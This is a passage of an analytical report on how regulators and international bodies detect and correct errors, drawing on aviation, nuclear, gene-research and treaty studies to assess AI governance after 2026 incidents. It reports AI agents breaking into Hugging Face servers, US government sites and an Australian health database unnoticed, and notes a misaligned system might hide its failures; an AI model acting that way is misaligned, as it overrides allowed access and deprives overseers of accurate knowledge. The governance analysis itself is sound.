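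The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing's own employees. Such delegation is common because manufacturers know their designs best and regulators cannot afford enough specialists. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know this when the agency certified the aircraft in March 2017. Regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's judgement, so they repeated its mistake.

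On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators quickly suspected the faulty sensor and MCAS, and within ten days the FAA had told airlines to remind pilots how to switch the system off. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

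China grounded the aircraft the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Because each country's regulator had kept the legal power to act alone, the others did not have to wait for the FAA, which had made the mistake. A single global body that had certified the aircraft would probably have been slower to reverse its own decision.

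The error was detected about 20 months after certification, and regulators grounded the aircraft four and a half months later. Regulators from nine other jurisdictions then joined a review of the FAA's work, which found that the agency had not understood MCAS well enough. In November 2020 the FAA cleared a redesigned version to fly, and European regulators agreed after carrying out their own review. Congress tightened the rules on delegation that December. These measures did not fix every problem at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place.

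### Nuclear plants: peer pressure and its limits

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply and part of the core melted. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had made much the same mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. In February 1978 an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later.

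By the end of 1979, American nuclear companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, spend weeks watching a plant's operators and then grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but it has revealed them to the chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of the others. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

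The political scientist Joseph Rees called American nuclear plant operators "hostages of each other", because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They could also share information easily, since most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. New federal rules also contributed to this decline.

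Peer pressure sometimes worked only when the state stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives left. INPO has also missed serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years despite visits from INPO and the federal regulator.

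At Chernobyl in April 1986, a flaw in the control rods helped to cause a far worse accident. The rods were meant to stop the reaction, but they could briefly increase it as they entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect during tests at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The Soviet government also told no other country about the accident until it made an announcement on 28 April, two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation.

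Governments corrected the failure to notify within six months of the accident. In September 1986 they adopted a convention that requires a country to report any accident that could affect another country's radiological safety, and it took effect in October. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which carries out INPO-style reviews in other countries. A 1994 convention added regular peer reviews of each government's safety record. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from an organisation based in China, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's work in this area as a model that balances enforceability with collaboration. That description suits weapons inspection better than plant safety, where governments are responsible for their own reactors and no international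 inspector can order one to close.

The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan shows that a warning can fail even when the operator has estimated the danger accurately. In 2002 a Japanese government research body concluded that a large tsunami could strike anywhere along that coast. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, used this conclusion to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant could withstand about 5.7 metres. TEPCO's managers asked for further study, and the company gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

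Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Experts disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and Japanese courts acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence. But TEPCO could have installed watertight doors or moved some backup generators uphill while the experts argued. WANO's reviews could not have helped much because they covered mainly how people ran a plant rather than whether its design suited the site. WANO later widened its reviews, and Japan replaced its regulator. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention to require safety upgrades at existing plants. The United States and other countries opposed this, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

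### Gene research: loosening the rules

An institution can also be too strict. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that this recombinant DNA could create a new disease, for instance if someone put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments.

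About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. They recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

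Evidence then accumulated that the risks were lower than many had feared. Specialists concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. To test the worst case, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

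The first major correction came about two and a half years after the original guidelines. It was possible because the NIH had an advisory committee that kept reviewing the rules and could change them without new legislation. Researchers also had a strong incentive to produce evidence that would free them from the restrictions. This incentive was useful, but it also gave them a reason to underestimate the danger, and scientists with an interest in the work dominated the early decisions.

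Asilomar is a weaker precedent for an international body than people sometimes suggest. The American guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily and other countries wrote similar ones. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme, which later used the new genetic methods.

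### How long the corrections took

| Error | Time to detect | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs damage the ozone layer | About 44 years, from first sales to the 1974 hypothesis | 15 years to the first treaty limits |
| Illegal CFC-11 production | About 5 years | About 1 year |
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | 20 months | 4½ months to grounding, 2 years to a fix |
| No instructions for the stuck valve | About 4 years, from the first similar reactor to the 1977 incident | Over 18 months, and only after an accident |
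| Control rods at Chernobyl | About 10 years, from the first reactor of that type to the 1983 tests | Over 2 years, and only after an accident |
| Weak tsunami defences at Fukushima | About 31 years, from opening to the 2002 forecast | No adequate remedy in the 9 years before the accident |
| Excessive limits on gene research | About 1 year | About 18 months |

Some of these dates are debatable, particularly for the nuclear cases, where "detection" means only that somebody had good evidence of the problem. But somebody did have that evidence before all three nuclear accidents and before the second 737 MAX crash. Better detection would have helped less than a rule about who had to act on a warning, and by when. OpenAI had the same weakness in 2026, when its staff noticed the agents' message board in May and did not stop the agents. People also raise many alarms that come to nothing, though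 historians rarely write about them, and an institution that acted on every alarm would soon lose its members' support.

### Which helpful conditions AI shares

Few producers made CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's early members included all the major ones, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Frontier AI also has few producers, but people can modify and run models with published weights almost anywhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that, compared with the climate problems governments have tackled, AI development moves faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately.

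The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell something else for the same refrigerators. A company that has to give up a more capable AI model has nothing equally valuable to sell instead, unless researchers find ways to make such models safer at little cost. Such research might therefore do more to make an agreement possible than further refining the treaty's text.

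AI companies share a reputation only to some extent. A serious accident at one could bring stricter rules for all of them, as it could for nuclear companies. But federal law also requires all American nuclear operators to contribute if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement, and they compete for the same customers, so one company's accident might benefit its rivals. Airlines are rivals too, but they have largely agreed not to compete on safety, which suggests that competition makes cooperation on safety harder but not impossible.

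The visibility of accidents probably matters most. Nobody can overlook a missing airliner, and investigators can usually recover its recorders. Some AI failures will be equally obvious, but OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until the victim announced it. A misaligned system might also hide its failures deliberately, a problem that scientists measuring chlorine do not face. Lessons about aircraft also stay useful longer, because airlines fly the same model for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months.

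### The trouble with studying successes

Hatz finds several proposals that would combine features of ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and other bodies into a new institution for AI. The proposals draw on bodies with good reputations. But if failed institutions had many of the same features, those features may not explain these bodies' success.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, followed much the same plan as the Montreal Protocol, with a framework convention first, binding limits for richer countries later and regular scientific assessments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the two in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* and finds that Kyoto led to only modest steps. He attributes much of the difference to the costs and benefits, especially for the United States. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit their country even if it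 acted alone, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent many skin cancers. Kyoto looked expensive for the United States, with much of the benefit going to other countries. The ozone negotiators therefore had an easier problem than the one in the simple treaty model described earlier, in which no country would adopt the measure alone. Sunstein also cautions that two treaties are too few to support general conclusions.

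Whaling shows that an adjustment procedure can fail when the members with the most to lose from a change can exempt themselves from it. The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up under a 1946 treaty, can change its catch limits every year by a three-quarters vote, without ratification. It also had scientific advisers, yet for its first two decades it kept the limits far too high, and whalers nearly wiped out the Antarctic blue whale. Any member could exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days, so the others hesitated to adopt limits that the main whaling countries would reject.

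## Statistical studies of treaties and international organisations

People can support almost any conclusion about treaties by choosing among famous examples such as the ozone treaty and the whaling commission. Some researchers have instead studied dozens or hundreds of treaties and organisations at once. Their results are mostly less encouraging than the histories of ozone and aviation.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

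In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on treaties' effects, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 224 quantitative studies and statistically pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones in a meta-analysis. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty.

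*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It reports no measurable effect in the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security.

Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for any AI body that could only collect reports and publish findings. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, already listed enforcement and policy field among the planned comparisons, so the enforcement result did not come from trying many comparisons until one showed an effect.

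Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, and effects looked larger when studies measured them from signing instead of from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. But governments may also sign a treaty when they are about to change their policies anyway.

The review's chief weakness is that it averages very different things. A Z-statistic rises with the amount of data, so a large study of a weak effect can score as high as a small study of a strong one. Some fields also have little rigorous research, and failing to measure an effect does not prove there is none. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. That goes too far, because governments probably accept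 sanctions most readily in treaties they already expect to keep.

### Why it is hard to compare members with outsiders

Selection bias arises when the countries that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out, in ways that affect the outcome. Suppose there are 100 countries, and 20 of them are interested in nuclear weapons. Half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they sign a treaty against it, and none of the other 80 will. The treaty therefore has no effect, but most of the interested countries stay out of it.

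| | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Countries not interested in weapons | 76 | 4 |
| Countries interested in weapons | 4 | 16 |
| Countries that start a programme | 2 | 8 |
| Share that start a programme | 2.5% | 40% |

Outsiders are 16 times as likely as members to start a nuclear weapons programme, so the treaty looks very effective even though it has no effect. The difference disappears if researchers compare only the countries interested in nuclear weapons, since half of the interested countries in each group start a programme. Governments don't publish their interest, so researchers have to estimate it.

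The political scientists Beth Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about how much accepting a treaty rule changes what governments do. Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments mostly kept to it. Von Stein argued in 2005 that much of this apparent effect arose because the governments that chose to accept the rule were already more likely to follow it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

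*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the apparent success of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): more than 190 countries have signed, only North Korea has left, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This might be because the countries that joined were already less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested this explanation in a 2016 study. They used governments' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

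This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty works, but a general willingness to join treaties is only a rough measure of whether a government wants nuclear weapons. Almost every country has also joined the NPT, so there are very few non-members for comparison. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, which had varying results, and examines whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all.

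Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. In the 2022 review, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to do the most harm of any treaty, including increasing child labour. It is hard to see how the convention could have caused that. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

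### How international organisations die

An institution can keep correcting itself only if it survives. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of these, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. The defunct organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within two decades.

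Governments formally dissolved 58 of the defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study and replaced another 61 with successors, as they replaced the League of Nations with the United Nations. Forty merged with or were absorbed into other organisations. Another 48 became inactive, which the study defines as showing no sign of activity for ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that governments often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. This is also a form of correction, though governments carry it out rather than the old organisation itself.

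Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to see which kinds of organisation were most at risk. The model compares death rates among organisations that still existed at each point in time. European organisations died at about seven times the rate of global ones. Technical and scientific organisations died at a rate about 40 per cent lower than economic ones. Security organisations died at a rate about 80 per cent higher than economic ones, if replacement by a successor counts as survival. An AI body might therefore be more likely to survive if governments saw it as a technical agency and not as part of their military rivalry.

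Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or its aftermath. They included nine of the 12 European organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death.

Organisations with more members also lasted longer, but this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. The data record only whether an organisation existed, so they count inactive organisations as surviving.

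Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal hasten an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can prompt reform. But an AI body without the United States or China would lack authority over many of the leading developers, so it might have little left to do even if it survived.

### Organisations that exist but do very little

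*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) classified 70 international organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013 as alive, zombies or dead in each year. Gray used a standard economic model to predict members' trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a common language. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than predicted. Across all years, about 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead.

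Gray then tested what distinguished the living organisations, and found that they tended to have staff with real power to act and headquarters in cities where people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its own employees for hardship there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, where this supplement was 25 per cent in 2007. A report that CARICOM commissioned found that the organisation had struggled to fill senior posts. An AI inspectorate would find hiring even harder in any city, because it would compete with AI companies for the same experts.

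Trade is an imperfect measure of success, since it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the organisation. Hardship pay is also an indirect measure of staff quality, and a violent city might weaken an organisation in other ways. An organisation might also move to more useful work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Gray's measure could count this change as failure, even though it looks like successful adaptation. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray uses four categories (life, stagnation, change, and decline or death) and compares each organisation's activity with its past activity.

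### How much flexibility governments write into treaties

Treaties are more flexible on paper than people often assume. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of the economic ones. In the whole sample, 70 per cent let members withdraw and 19 per cent contain an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily set aside a duty in exceptional circumstances. Most do not set up an intergovernmental body.

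An end date can serve as a correction procedure because it forces members to decide whether they still want the agreement. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. They also hold a review conference every five years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Koremenos, finds that governments are more likely to choose a fixed duration when they are more uncertain about the future. Governments could sign a short-term AI treaty that lapses unless they renew it, but a rival that had gained a lead by then might refuse to renew.

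These figures measure what governments wrote into treaties, not whether anyone used the clauses or whether they worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections would score well in such a count, though no member has ever requested one. Withdrawal and escape clauses mostly help governments that want to do less. An institution that discovers a new danger needs a way for its members to do more, such as the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause.

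### Why arms control is rare

Studies of existing treaties leave out the agreements that governments never made. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though they could save enormous sums by doing so and could catch cheats by letting in enough inspectors.

Their answer, which they set out in a mathematical model, is that inspection reveals too much. Suppose a deal will hold only if inspectors have at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance would reveal enough military secrets to make an attack tempting. No level of inspection then satisfies both governments. A deal becomes possible if the required chance falls below 50 per cent, or if a new method can reach 70 per cent while revealing less.

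Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. He feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. In the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to several limits that satellites could check. They accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles only after finding a way to protect other secrets.

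These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, so they are not necessarily representative. Domestic politics or other factors could also explain some of the failures. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political uncertainty, from a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

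AI looks like a difficult case under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be harder to check when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian technology, and they describe cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this point, arguing that agreements on technology with both civilian and military uses become harder when inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart, and when the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Both conditions apply to frontier models. A data centre might be training a medical assistant or a cyber weapon, and an inspector who could tell which might also learn valuable commercial and military secrets.

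### Where the statistics and the histories disagree

Both the statistical studies and the individual cases support the case for enforcement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that had not joined, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that North Korea's nuclear declaration was false but could not make the country comply. The finding that technical organisations tend to survive is also consistent with the long record of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

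Hoffman and colleagues found that transparency had no benefit on average, yet atmospheric measurements exposed illegal CFC-11 production and helped to end it. One likely reason for the difference is that many treaties rely on governments to report on themselves, whereas the CFC-11 stations measured the air directly. The ozone treaty also combined transparency with trade restrictions, so its success does not show that transparency would have worked alone. Its success is also compatible with the poor average for environmental treaties, since an average can include a few very good results.

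Organisations with many members last longer, but treaties negotiated in smaller forums seem to have larger effects. An AI body might gain some of both advantages by starting with the few countries that develop frontier models and admitting others later, though none of these studies tested that sequence.

Neither the histories nor the samples include a technology that changed as fast as AI. Researchers need years of data to estimate a treaty's effect, so they mostly study older agreements. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's sample stops with organisations founded in 2005, and Gray's data end in 2013. The International Telecommunication Union has adapted from telegraphs to satellites, but it was founded in 1865 and had decades to adapt. None of the main studies measured how quickly the technology a treaty governed was changing, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much a faster pace would reduce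 a treaty's chances of success.

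## Observation: how AI bodies, governments and companies have responded to failures

The response to the AI failures of 2026 is the closest thing to direct evidence of how institutions cope with a technology that changes as fast as AI. The statistical studies cannot show this, although the 2026 record covers only a few months. People diagnosed the failures fairly well. Detection depended mostly on victims, researchers and the companies themselves, because no international inspector exists. At international meetings, governments agreed on little beyond promises, so any enforcement came from national governments and from companies restraining themselves. Hardly anyone had the job of checking whether a remedy worked.

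### Who finds the failures

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing frontier models in late 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such institutes. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with published weights, and found that small differences in method changed the scores. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents. Common rules depend on this kind of work, because two governments cannot apply the same limit if they test the same model and get different results.

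In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes the group's role quite accurately. The network compares and improves test methods, but it cannot demand a model from a company, inspect a training run or order a model's withdrawal.

The failures of mid-2026 came to light in other ways. Hugging Face itself caught the attack on its servers. OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that Transluce, an independent research lab, found these intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

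Disclosure took even longer in an Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health database in June. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, and days later omitted the case from a list of incidents published with its own reporting protocol. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute had reported its own failed test within 11 days of starting it.

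European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 generally gives large developers 15 days to report critical ones. But the California law covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so a developer might not have to report that its agent broke into a company's servers. No treaty requires governments to warn each other about AI incidents, though they adopted one for nuclear accidents within six months of Chernobyl.

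### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations now has the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which can help diagnose problems, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both to a 2024 report by a UN advisory body.

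The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It asked the panel to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects every year without prescribing policy, and it excluded military uses. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

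On 1 July, less than five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which policymakers who wait for clear scientific evidence may get it too late to use it.

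The AI panel's first single-issue brief, on misaligned agents, came out on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach and 26 days after OpenAI's technical report. The UN's climate panel usually takes more than five years to produce a full assessment, though its reports are much longer. A quick, independent diagnosis is especially useful to governments that have no AI experts of their own. But the AI panel has no power to demand evidence, so it could have explained less if OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had not published as much as they did.

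The Global Dialogue is much slower. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on the second day, four days before the Hugging Face breach, and the officials in Geneva probably didn't know the tests had restarted. Hickok and colleagues list what Guterres announced there: a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These may all be worthwhile, but none would help anyone find or stop a misaligned agent. The next Dialogue is in May 2027. If AI capability doubled every six months, it would more than triple between the two meetings.

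### The Security Council and the American position

On 23 September the UN Security Council discussed the risks of frontier AI at a meeting that France convened as the Council's president. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

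Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, briefed the Council along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio called for a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities and secure channels for warnings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states verify each other's commitments. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face went furthest on transparency, suggesting that companies be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what their agents did.

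The executives' testimony is more persuasive in some ways because they were asking for rules on their own industry. But large companies can also benefit from standards they help write. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents.

The meeting was a briefing, and the American government had already made clear that it wanted little to follow from it. President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. At the Council, where the United States can veto any binding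 resolution, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The US had already taken this position in June, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) points out that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

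A reasonable argument for leaving authority over AI with national governments is that a single global body might spread one mistake everywhere. National regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the American regulator, but only because each had binding powers over aircraft in its own airspace. The American government, by contrast, has mostly asked AI companies to regulate themselves.

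The most visible response came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that he called "morally binding". The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Görgen adds that each company is to designate a team to prevent unintended intrusions.

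These are sensible measures, and they cover the first few steps of the correction loop. But Görgen notes that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose a penalty. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the accord but gave no details. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution", but no court can enforce it. The signatories left room for turning the measures into law later.

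### Talks between the United States and China

Although the United States objected to global governance, it announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Together, the two governments have jurisdiction over most frontier developers, so an agreement between them could matter more than one among a hundred other countries.

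A communication channel could speed up responses. If an agent that escaped from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid, for example, a quick explanation might stop China from treating it as an act of war. But a channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. It also can't help a company or government that has not noticed its own agents' behaviour.

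Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Without an agreed text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement. Still, the two leaders are discussing control of AI, and arms control theory suggests that rivals rarely get much further at the start.

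### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

Nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed set of promises in Paris on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Some of the promises are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Firmer commitments | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository | The existing network of institutes can help to make methods comparable |
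| Safety standards | Comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Stopping a model | Developers build ways to shut down models within their control, including in training and internal use | None |
| Incidents | Governments give whistleblowers confidential channels | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
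| Liability | None | Governments recognise the need for clear laws on large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Published weights | None | Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards |

The promise about shutting down models is the most relevant to misalignment, because it covers training and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, which rules about released products might not have covered. However, OpenAI was already able to stop that test but lacked a rule about when to do so, and the declaration does not provide one.

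The promise to follow safety standards has a similar gap. It relies on national authorities, and the US federal government has no binding safety standards for frontier models, although OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the country. The weakest part concerns incidents, where the signatories agreed only to consider whether a mechanism would be useful. Every speaker who briefed the Security Council 47 days earlier, on 23 September, had wanted better incident reporting.

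The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did any Chinese company. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either, although their leaders had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Some of the governments and companies that did not sign may have refused, and others may not have taken part.

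This membership is still better than it first looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models in the world and accepted commitments that their own government did not. But the declaration sets no deadlines or review date, and it makes no one responsible for checking whether the signatories meet their commitments.

### The order that shut down two models

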